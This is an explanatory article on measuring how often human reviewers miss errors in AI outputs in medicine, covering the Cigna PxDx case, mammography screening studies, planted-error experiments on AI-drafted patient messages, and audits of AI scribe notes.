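Cigna members sued the company in California in July 2023. On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case proceed in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. The company argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors were the ones using PxDx. Drozd held that the plans' wording did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

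Drozd also cited the 1.2 seconds, writing that doctors who spent so little time allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm. But a judge at this stage assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not confirm the figure.

The judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly refused to pay, because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The surviving claims concern who made the decisions, so the plaintiffs could win without proving how often the software was wrong, as in the UnitedHealth case over nH Predict. Three of the six plaintiffs lost these claims too, after Cigna gave evidence that PxDx had not handled their bills. Cigna had found none of the letters it sends with PxDx denials.

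The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed another plaintiff in August 2026, leaving two. Later that month, both sides asked for slightly later deadlines in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The plaintiffs would file their request for class-action status by 29 October 2026, and the last written arguments on it would be due in March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. By the end of August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, which may eventually show where the 1.2 seconds came from.

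### Sixteen seconds per mammogram

A short review can also be sensible. The best evidence comes from PRAIM, a study of AI in the German breast screening programme that covered 463,094 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

Two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, and each could choose to use viewing software with an AI. If at least one did, the examination belonged to the AI group. The AI tagged 59% of examinations in this group as normal and selected the most suspicious 1.5% for a "safety net". If a radiologist read one of these suspicious examinations as normal, the software displayed a warning, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The remaining examinations had neither a tag nor a warning.

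The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 for unclassified ones and 99 for safety-net ones. If a proper reading had to take at least 60 seconds, more than half of the examinations tagged normal would fail. Yet radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate did not rise.

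The radiologists spent more time where cancer was more likely. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal and 1,659 among the other 105,848. The mean reading times were 39 and 67 seconds. At that pace, reading every examination once would take about 84 hours for each cancer found in the normal-tagged group and a little over one hour for each cancer in the rest. (The mean for normal-tagged examinations is more than twice the median because some readings took much longer. Those may have been difficult images, or the radiologist may have left the room.)

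Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. Screening would therefore have found nearly all of the same cancers if readers had cut the time they spent on these examinations from 16 seconds to zero.

However, PRAIM doesn't show how many cancers the 16-second readings missed. The 20 cancers are AI errors that radiologists caught. Counting the errors they missed requires data on cancers diagnosed later, which the study did not yet have. The software timed readings only in the AI group, so we can't tell how much the tag sped radiologists up. More than half of the women in that group also had a second radiologist who read without the AI, so a quick reading was often not the only one.

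The groups also may not be fully comparable, because radiologists sometimes used the AI viewer for examinations already tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but a randomised trial would have avoided the problem. The paper lists an affiliation with Vara, which makes the AI.

The evidence supporting the quick readings in PRAIM comes from biopsy results. Judging PxDx the same way would require checking a random sample of its denials against the patients' records. In both systems, the time spent on each case limits how much checking reviewers could have done, but measuring the error rate requires other evidence.

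### Linking review times to errors

To find out whether fast reviews let more errors through, an auditor could sort signed outputs into time bands, such as under and over ten seconds, and draw a random sample from each. Independent experts who don't know the review times would then compare the AI's original output with the signed version and the source material, which would give a miss rate for each band.

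To estimate the overall escape rate, the auditor has to weight each time band's escape rate by that band's share of all reviews. Suppose 90% of reviews take under ten seconds and 2% of those outputs contain an escaped error, compared with 1% of outputs from slower reviews. The overall escape rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 1% = 1.9%. An auditor who sampled equal numbers from each band and didn't weight the results would report 1.5%.

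Differences in difficulty can reverse the apparent effect of time, because reviewers slow down for hard cases. In this invented example, slow reviews miss a smaller share of errors in easy cases and in hard ones:

| | Fast reviews: AI errors missed | Slow reviews: AI errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Hard cases | 12 of 20 (60%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All cases | 20 of 100 (20%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

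Slow reviews look worse in the bottom row only because most of them were of hard cases. PRAIM's times have the same problem, since the examinations that took 99 seconds were the ones the AI rated most suspicious. An auditor should therefore compare fast and slow reviews of similar items, for example those with the same AI score, and preferably by the same reviewer.

Corrections can bias the result the other way. A doctor who spots a wrong dose after 10 seconds and spends 50 seconds fixing it logs a minute, while a doctor who misses the error logs 10 seconds. Slow reviews would then seem to catch more errors even if the extra time didn't help find them. Timing each review only up to the first edit removes much of this bias, but this measure can't be used for reviews without edits.

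The audit also has to be large. If the AI errs in 5% of outputs, 400 audited items in a band contain about 20 AI errors. If reviewers missed four of them, the miss rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 44%.

A laboratory study avoids several of these difficulties. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists in Singapore read 500 mammograms twice, first without AI and then with it. A research assistant recorded the time for every case. Biopsies had confirmed the 250 cancers, and the other women had either a benign biopsy or two years without a cancer diagnosis. This produced 17,000 timed readings with known answers. The published sensitivities imply that radiologists missed a cancer about 1,500 times while using the AI, which is enough to sort the misses by reading time.

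Because all 17 radiologists read the same images, an analyst could compare quick and slow readings of the same mammogram, which would hold difficulty constant. To measure escaped AI errors, the analyst would keep only the mammograms that the AI had scored wrongly. Goh and colleagues instead used the times to compare reading speed with and without AI. Their results might not carry over to routine work, where nobody times radiologists with a stopwatch and around six women in 1,000 have cancer, compared with half in the study.

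Records from routine care could support the same analysis. The Northwestern study of AI-drafted X-ray reports measured reporting time, and blinded reviewers judged the accuracy of 800 signed reports. PRAIM's timings will become more informative once researchers can match them to later cancers. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow up the 1,156 cases in which a radiologist rejected the safety net's warning. Some of these may turn out to be cancers that a radiologist missed despite examining the images for a long time.

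### When review time becomes a target

An institution worried about hasty sign-off might require a minimum time per case. If an insurer required 60 seconds, a doctor could open a claim, answer some email and sign when the minute was up. The average would rise to at least 60 seconds, and according to the formula, every claim could then have had a real check. The log would no longer provide evidence of hasty review, even if the doctor was reading no more than before. Axon's minimum for edits to police reports has a similar weakness, since officers can meet it by moving words around.

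Some evasion would be detectable. A doctor who opened ten claims in separate windows could have ten timers running at once, and the logged hours might add up to more than a working day. But nobody can tell from a log whether a doctor spent a given minute reading or waiting.

Even honest compliance could waste effort. In PRAIM, raising the mean reading time for normal-tagged examinations from 39 to 60 seconds would add about 900 hours, counting one reading per examination. That time might be better spent on the suspicious examinations.

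Pressure to work quickly also distorts the record. According to ProPublica, Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. A hospital or insurer would learn more if it used review times to choose which cases to audit and did not reward or punish reviewers for their speed. The audit would take extra cases from the fastest reviews and a random sample of the rest.

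The audit would still have to establish which outputs were wrong, and that is slow and expensive when errors are rare. A log may show that a doctor sent an AI-drafted reply to a patient within seconds and without edits, but this was a mistake only if the draft was wrong. Researchers can know in advance which drafts are wrong by planting the errors themselves.

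## AI-drafted patient messages: planting errors to see who catches them

Many patients can message their doctor through a portal, a secure website or app linked to their medical record. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help staff handle these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The software drafts a reply, which the doctor can send unchanged, edit or ignore. A patient who receives wrong advice may never find out, so complaints would reveal few of the errors.

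Researchers can plant known errors in some drafts, mix these with sound ones, and check the replies each doctor sends. The miss rate is the share of planted errors that remain in those replies. Because the researchers know which errors they planted, they don't have to search for them later or work out whether the draft or the doctor introduced them.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues published an experiment with planted errors in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the design. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which were faulty. The researchers checked whether each physician removed the error from a faulty reply before "sending" it to a fictitious patient.

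Medical Economics lists the four faults:

- The draft misspelled the name of a medicine.
- The draft gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
- The patient described urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the draft did not treat them as urgent.
- A child had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses.

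At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. Only one physician corrected all four errors. Between seven and nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least four others therefore edited each draft but left the error in, so a hospital could not have taken edits as proof of careful review.

In a survey afterwards, 19 of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 18 said they trusted the AI's performance, and 15 believed the drafts were safe to use. Since 19 physicians had sent at least one error, at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had done so.

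The counts imply that the physicians missed at least 54 (13 + 13 + 13 + 15) of 80 chances to catch an error, or 67.5%. PcMED Project reports an average of 66.6%, slightly below that minimum, but by either figure the physicians missed about two thirds of the errors.

Counting only the planted errors, the escape rate was 15% (54 of 360 replies). That figure depends on the researchers' decision to make 22% of the drafts faulty, so only the miss rate could apply outside the experiment.

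### Eighty decisions about four errors

The 80 decisions were not independent, because a careful physician will tend to catch several errors and a hurried one to miss several. If they had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 57% to 77%. In the extreme case, where each physician catches every error or none, 80 decisions carry no more information than 20 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 46% to 84%. The right interval is somewhere between these two.

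Testing only four errors is a bigger limitation. Recruiting 1,000 physicians would give a precise miss rate for these four drafts but wouldn't show how often physicians miss other kinds of error. The miss rates were similar across very different errors, which is mildly reassuring. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, note that the physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of both omissions and plain factual errors. But the researchers chose which errors to plant, and nearly every physician might have noticed a draft that greeted the patient by the wrong name.

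*Augmentation or erosion?* recounts a larger experiment in radiology that also produced high miss rates. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

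Some of these mistakes would have happened without AI, since a busy doctor writing a reply from scratch might also take ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. The message experiment can't show how often, because everyone worked from a draft. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* made the comparison for diagnosis, using the AI's own errors rather than planted ones. Physicians who saw a wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the software hid its wrong suggestion, physicians still made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant, and even if it is real, most of the matching errors would probably have occurred anyway.

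### Estimating how many errors remain

Software engineers have used planted errors since the 1970s to estimate how many bugs remain in a program, a method called error seeding. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to H. D. Mills and traces the statistics to wildlife surveys. Biologists catch some fish, tag them and put them back. If a fifth of the fish in a later catch have tags, the tagged fish are probably about a fifth of the population.

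Suppose someone plants *S* errors in a batch of documents. Reviewers who don't know where they are find *s* of them, and also find *n* natural errors. Then

estimated natural errors in total = *n* × *S* ÷ *s*.

If the reviewers find 15 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is 75%. If they also find 30 natural errors at the same rate, there are 30 × 20 ÷ 15 = 40 natural errors in total, and the reviewers missed 10 of them.

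The estimate is unstable when the numbers are small. In the Air Force report's example, a program has 80 natural bugs and 20 planted ones, and a tester finds 25 bugs in total. If five of these are planted, the formula gives the correct answer, 20 × 20 ÷ 5 = 80. If six are planted it gives 63, and if four are planted it gives 105. In the example where 15 of 20 planted errors were caught, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 53% to 89%, so the number of natural errors left could be from about 4 to 26.

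The method also assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If natural errors are harder to find, the estimate is too low, and planting more errors won't correct it. In the table, the number of natural errors that reviewers found stays at 30, and only their true catch rate for natural errors changes.

| True catch rate for natural errors | Natural errors in total | Natural errors left | Formula's estimate of errors left |
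|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33 | 3 | 10 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 25% | 120 | 90 | 10 |

The formula estimates ten in every row because it uses only the catch rate for planted errors. The Air Force report describes the likely problem, which is that the method estimates only the number of easier bugs if others are so obscure that testers hardly ever find them.

### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

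An early experiment partly supports the equal-difficulty assumption. Researchers put single errors into 17 independently written programs that did the same job, producing 408 faulty versions, and measured how long each ran before failing. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* reports that some planted errors were much harder to find than others, and that natural errors varied too. So planted errors can be as hard to find as natural ones. But the formula works only if both kinds have the same *average* catch rate, which a similar range of difficulty doesn't guarantee.

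Planted errors may also differ from natural ones in how much they matter. Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RadMatch* while building a benchmark for software that grades radiology reports. They had a language model write three altered versions of each of 100 CT reports, with zero to seven errors per version. They intended every error to be clinically significant. Two radiologists, who didn't know what the model had been told to change, then compared each altered report with the original. They recorded every error they saw and whether it would change the patient's treatment or follow-up.

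The radiologists rated only 29% of the errors they recorded as significant. More than half of the recorded errors were false findings added in the altered report, and the radiologists judged 71% of these insignificant. Invented findings are often harmless, like a small cyst that no doctor would act on. Almost all the recorded errors were planted, not errors the language model introduced by itself, because the radiologists recorded only three errors in 32 readings of reports without planted ones.

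This would be a serious problem for a hospital that measured its miss rate the same way. Suppose it plants 100 supposedly serious false findings and its radiologists leave 50 of them in. If 71 of the 100 are harmless, the radiologists may have noticed many of those and not bothered to delete them. Their miss rate for the 29 serious ones could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Independent experts should therefore grade the severity of the planted errors before the test, though they won't always agree. In the benchmark, the two radiologists agreed less on the number of significant errors than on the total number of errors (0.40 against 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement). The misspelled medicine in the message experiment is also hard to grade. The error hardly matters if a pharmacist can easily guess the right name, but it is dangerous if the misspelling is the name of another drug.

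Natural errors in patient messages are also a mix of conspicuous and subtle ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker on drafts for 1,570 real messages. The 132 drafts that clinicians had used averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 for the 1,438 they had discarded. The discarded drafts more often had conspicuous faults, such as the wrong name in the greeting or another patient's data. A few subtle clinical errors, including failure to tell the patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the used drafts. The difference for the urgent-care error was 1.1 percentage points, or between one and two drafts out of 132, so it could easily be chance.

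If the pattern is real, the blood clot and the ketoacidosis were good choices for an experiment because they resemble the errors that clinicians miss in practice. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives an example that wasn't planted. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea, and the AI suggested telling her that the medicine might require changes to her diet. The physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

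Because the experiment asks everyone to review and edit every draft, it may include errors that would never have reached a patient. In routine use, a doctor who dislikes a draft can ignore it and write a new reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending.

Planted errors also differ from natural ones in tests of software reviewers. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and seven escaped every system. All seven were omissions, so a test with fewer omissions would have made the software look better. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how this mix of errors compares with the mix in real papers. Fox and colleagues compared planted and natural omissions in clinical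 notes and found that their AI checkers had higher detection and false-alarm rates on the natural ones. Developers who test automated citation checkers with planted errors need to make the same comparison.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

A test with too many planted errors can understate the miss rate, even if the errors are perfectly realistic. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a laboratory study described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When people expect to find nothing, they stop looking sooner and are less willing to call an ambiguous shape a target.

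The effect also seems to occur among specialists doing their normal jobs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session and missed an average of 12% of the cancers.

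The cancers missed in routine work were visible on the mammograms. In the laboratory, all six radiologists found seven of the 15, and at least one found each of the other eight. The laboratory readings also produced more false alarms than routine work (27% of normal mammograms, against 20%), although that difference was not statistically significant. We would expect both results if people become more willing to report a suspicious shape when cancer is common.

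In the message experiment, 22% of the drafts were faulty. If dangerous errors occur in only 1% of real drafts, doctors may miss more than two thirds of them. Similarly, the language model that acted as the reviewer in Lijo's experiment missed far more errors when told to expect few. But minor faults in AI drafts are common, and a doctor who corrects the tone of every second message is at least reading the text. It is unknown whether that helps the doctor notice when a draft misses an emergency.

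Participants in an experiment also know that they are being watched, and may take more care than they would at the end of a long clinic. The laboratory radiologists' lower miss rate may be partly due to this rather than to how common the cancers were. Evans and colleagues doubt it, because they would expect radiologists to try harder for patients they believed to be real. Physicians in the message experiment likewise knew that no patient could be harmed, so taking part in an experiment could have raised or lowered their miss rate. On balance, the miss rate for dangerous errors in drafts that doctors use is more likely to be above two thirds than below it, but no live study of patient messages has tested this.

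### Planting errors in live work

Airport security routinely plants fake threats in live work. In threat image projection, software adds the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, the software shows a message that the threat was artificial and removes the image so that the screener can check the real bag. If the screener clears the bag, the software reports the miss. The airport gets a miss rate from ordinary shifts, and the screeners don't know in advance which bags are tests.

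Planting errors often would change the behaviour the test is meant to measure, because errors would become less rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested whether adding fake targets to a simulated screening task would make people more alert. Participants found more of the targets, but in one experiment their false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. Measuring the ordinary miss rate therefore requires planting errors sparingly.

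If a group of clinics sent 10,000 AI-drafted replies a year and planted an error in 1% of the drafts, it would plant 100 errors. If its doctors missed 67 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would be about 57% to 75%. That is precise enough to judge the group, but if it had 20 doctors, each would see only about five planted errors, which is far too few to rank them.

The mammogram study shows how to protect patients. The researchers obtained ethical approval, and the radiologists agreed beforehand to take part without knowing which cases were tests. The test cases had invented names and identification numbers, and the researchers kept the readings out of the official records. If a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on a test case, they learned that it was a test. No radiologist reported recognising a test case.

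Patient messages are harder to fake because family doctors know many of their patients and might notice an invented one. Testers could instead plant an error in the draft reply to a real patient. The portal would then have to hold the reply after the doctor pressed "send", restore the original draft and ask the doctor to review it again. If the hold failed even once, the test could injure someone. Testers should exclude urgent messages, since even a working hold delays the reply. That would leave out messages like the one about the child with ketoacidosis, so testing for the most dangerous errors would still require a simulation. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends an isolated copy of the messaging system for early tests, which puts no patients at risk but doesn't reproduce the conditions of a normal working day.

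A law firm could plant a misquoted judgment in a draft brief, but its document system would have to block filing until someone had removed the error. If the block caused the firm to miss a deadline, it would harm the client, and if the error escaped, it would mislead the court. It would be safer to plant errors in copies of briefs from closed cases and assign them as ordinary checking work. The firm should not bill a client for the time spent on these checks.

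In both professions, someone outside the review team should record every planted error alongside the clean text, and confirm after each test that no copy of the faulty version remains. This matters most for medical records, where a false statement can spread quickly. The planted errors should be modeled on mistakes the AI has actually made, in roughly the same proportions. Finding those mistakes requires auditing its ordinary output, which for clinical notes can begin with the recording of the visit.

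## AI-written clinical notes: comparing the recording, the draft and the signed note

In the pilot described in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, clinicians using an AI scribe asked for the patient's consent and recorded the visit on a phone. A draft was usually ready in less than a minute. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model condenses it into a draft note (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026, *For the record*). The clinician then edits the draft and signs it.

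An auditor who has the recording can check the draft against it for errors, then see which of those errors remain in the signed note. The auditor doesn't have to plant mistakes or wait for a later diagnosis.

The recording is a good but incomplete reference standard, because doctors don't say all their findings aloud. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, a Dutch study by van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026), almost all of the 12 family doctors said the scribe got the physical examination wrong and they had to type it themselves.

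The scribe's transcript is a weaker standard than the recording. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* reports an average of 13.9 errors per simulated visit in the transcripts of four products. About a fifth of these errors carried over into the notes, and an auditor who checked the notes against the transcript would count them as correct. Auditors also need to understand every language on the recording. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated visit in which the clinician asked in English about black stools or bright-red blood, but the interpreter asked in Spanish only about the blood. The patient said no, and both AI scribes tested recorded that the patient had neither.

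### Dictated notes from 2016

The clearest count of errors before and after review predates scribes based on language models. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) studied notes that doctors dictated in 2016 at two US health systems. Software transcribed the dictation, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it.

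The researchers took a stratified random sample of 217 notes by 144 doctors. To create the reference standard, a student typed out each recording, replaying it at different speeds and checking inaudible parts against the medical record. Annotators then marked the errors in each version of the note. Two physicians decided which errors were clinically significant, meaning they could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care. In one example, the software wrote verapamil, a heart drug, instead of Rapamune, a drug that prevents organ rejection.

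| Version of the note | Notes with a significant error | Significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| Signed by the doctor | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

O'Kane and colleagues cite the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. It does, but most of the improvement came from the transcriptionists, who cut significant errors by 91%, from 468 to 41. The doctors then cut the remaining errors by about half, to 21. Doctors who use an AI scribe usually have no transcriptionist, so the doctors' figure is more relevant. It is also imprecise, because even if the errors were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 34% to 64%.

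The doctors may have caught a larger share of the errors than the net reduction suggests, because they could also have introduced new ones. They added information to 59 of the notes. If those additions contained five significant errors, the doctors must have corrected 25 of the original 41, or 61%.

Doctors removed a smaller share of the trivial errors (27%), perhaps because they saw some and didn't bother to fix them. But 16 signed notes still contained the marks that transcriptionists leave where they can't make out a word, and in three of those notes the missing word was clinically significant. These marks are hard to miss, so some doctors had probably signed without reading the whole note.

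The fall in the number of faulty notes can differ from the catch rate, the share of errors corrected, because a note stays faulty until someone corrects its last error. Between the software's draft and the signed note, the number of faulty notes fell by 88% and the number of significant errors by 96%. The difference between the two measures can be much larger. If ten drafts contain five errors each and the doctor corrects four in every draft, the catch rate is 80%, but all ten notes are still faulty. If nine drafts contain one error each and a tenth contains 11, a doctor who corrects the nine and signs the tenth unread reduces the number of faulty notes by 90%, but the catch rate is only 45%.

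Even with the recordings, Zhou and colleagues probably undercounted the errors. Two annotators both checked 33 of the texts and found 329 errors between them, but only one annotator had marked 158 of those. Most were minor, though 32 involved clinical information. A single annotator checked most of the other texts.

Doctors may also catch a different share of errors when the draft comes from an AI scribe. A dictation contains the words the doctor wanted in the note, so almost any departure from it is a mistake. A visit is a conversation, and the auditor has to decide what belonged in the note. Speech recognition errors are often nonsense, such as "cereal" for "serial", whereas a language model's errors tend to read smoothly. In the census of AI drafts by Fox and colleagues, two of the three products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. On one call, the clinician said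 they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the draft had a physical examination section that described the rash.

### Doctors who assess their own drafts

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated this count for AI scribes by checking signed notes against recordings to see how many errors remain. Some researchers do start from recordings. UW Medicine (2026) describes a study that compared notes from 11 AI scribes with notes from 18 human note-takers on five standardised visits, but it didn't compare drafts with signed notes. Evaluations in real clinics have mostly relied on what doctors report.

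In a pilot by Taylor and colleagues, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The researchers asked each physician to assess 20 drafts, but most assessed fewer, for a total of 356. Physicians recorded four types of error and rated the severity of each from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potential for serious and imminent harm).

| Type of error | Drafts affected | Rated 1–3 | Rated 4–5 |
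|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: the doctor would have included it | 64 (18.0%) | 57 | 7 |
| Hallucination: the AI made it up | 41 (11.5%) | 32 | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion: discussed, but wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 28 | 5 |
| Bias against a vulnerable group | 4 (1.1%) | 2 | 2 |

Omissions were the most common errors, but physicians rated 22% of the hallucinations as serious, compared with 11% of the omissions. The ratings were subjective. Physicians gave a 3 to a false statement that a patient was on methadone, and a 5 to the omission of a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

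A physician who overlooks an invented symptom will report no hallucination and sign the note with the symptom in it, so the survey leaves out the errors that escape review. Physicians reported potentially serious errors in 5.3% of the drafts. That figure is compatible with different rates of escaped errors, even if each faulty draft had only one such error and physicians corrected every one they noticed. If they noticed 80% of them, 6.6% of drafts were faulty and 1.3% of signed notes still are. If they noticed half, 10.6% of drafts were faulty and 5.3% of signed notes still are.

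*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical group in Hawaii that used the same method. Over three months, 79 clinicians produced more than 25,600 notes with an AI scribe and audited their own notes before filing them. In 494 ratings, they scored 86.6% of notes at 4 or 5 out of 5 for accuracy.

Another result from Hawaii suggests caution about self-reports. The number of clinicians who said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours fell from 25 to 6. The records software logged a reduction of less than four minutes a day, which was not statistically significant. The log figures are for the 45 heaviest users, so the two groups are not quite the same, but the clinicians seem to have overestimated the benefit.

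Kaiser Permanente's *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* also describes a safety check based on clinicians' feedback, done before a rollout to 40 hospitals and 600 medical offices. Feedback can reveal what kinds of error occur. Physicians quoted in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) had seen AI scribes confuse names and mix up speakers when several people attended a visit. Some errors certainly reach the record. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found mistranscribed drugs and diagnoses. Reports like these don't measure how often errors escape review.

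### Why edits are a poor substitute

Software can count edits automatically, but the count is an ambiguous measure of quality because a low edit rate, like an unedited note, can mean good drafts or careless review. According to the vendor's figures for 960 notes in the Davis pilot, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians.

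The vendor's formula is also a problem because it divides the number of words added, replaced or deleted by the number of words in the final note. If a doctor only deletes 200 words from a 400-word draft, the formula gives 200 ÷ 200, or 100% changed, even though the AI wrote every remaining word.

Looking at what doctors changed is more informative. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) classified 713 edits from 200 notes. Of these, 40.0% involved orders and tests, 30.3% symptoms and 27.3% medications. One clinician changed "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg", which looks like a correction. Another changed "cramping" to "cramping at night", which might restore something the patient said or add something the doctor already knew. The researchers had no recordings, so they couldn't tell which. They also sampled only notes that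 clinicians had edited, which excludes any that a doctor signed without reading.

Personal habit accounts for much of the variation in editing. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) reports that editing differed between clinicians by more than their specialties could explain. The physician who changed 1.9% of the words and the one who changed 69.3% might have signed equally accurate notes.

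The Melbourne emergency department study, *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, came closest to making the full comparison, with a transcript, draft and final note for each of 248 visits. Doctors made 872 additions to the drafts, and 722 of them (83%) were information already in the transcript. Many of these were probably omissions that the doctors caught, but some may have been details that the AI reasonably left out and the doctor preferred to include. The researchers wanted to estimate how much time the scribe saved, so they did not count what was still missing or wrong in the final notes, but the same files could provide a first estimate of those remaining errors.

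### Errors that leave nothing to read

A doctor can find an invented symptom by reading the draft, but can find a missing one only by remembering the conversation or going back to the recording. Memory fades, and the doctor may see several other patients before reviewing the note. In the Davis pilot, physicians assessed their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit. In the 2018 study, doctors signed half of the dictated notes more than 23 hours after the text came back. In one of those notes, the doctor had prescribed oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", which left what looked like a complete instruction, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored the missing words.

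The reasoning that omissions are the hardest errors to catch is stronger than the evidence for it. In the 2018 study, the doctors' review reduced missing-word errors by 24%, added-word errors by 18% and all other errors by 39%. Missing words were therefore no harder to catch than added ones. However, most of these errors were trivial, and a missing word is not the same as a missing fact. In the experiment with planted errors in patient messages, doctors also caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes.

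Counts of omissions depend heavily on what the auditor thinks a note should contain. Fox and colleagues found that omissions made up 23.1% of all errors in their audit, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits. The share of notes with an omission differed much less, at 15.4% in their audit and 18% in the Davis pilot.

An auditor can find omissions more easily by listing the clinically important facts from the recording, then looking for each one in the signed note. In a study of automated checkers, Fox and colleagues found that a similar approach helped language models, which were better at confirming that a particular fact was present than at noticing that one was missing.

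### Following errors after the signature

In *AI Scribes*, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) called the safety of AI scribes an urgent unanswered question. In a reply that August, Sorin and Klang proposed that researchers trace errors from the visit to the draft, the signed note, and then later notes, referrals, orders, patient instructions, registries and AI summaries. At each step, they would check whether the information was complete and correct, whether anyone had corrected it, and whether it affected care.

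The proposal contains no data, but a study based on it could measure the discovery rate, which is unknown for clinical notes. The rate would be easier to measure for false statements than for omissions, because a researcher can search later records for a wrong dose but not for missing text. Zhou and colleagues did something similar on a very small scale when they checked the later records of patients whose signed notes still had blanks. They found no sign that the omissions had persisted.

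Auditing current patients' records also raises an ethical problem, because an auditor who finds a wrong dose has to get it corrected, and that ends the observation. The researchers would have to work from older notes and reconstruct what happened, which is possible only if someone has kept the recordings.

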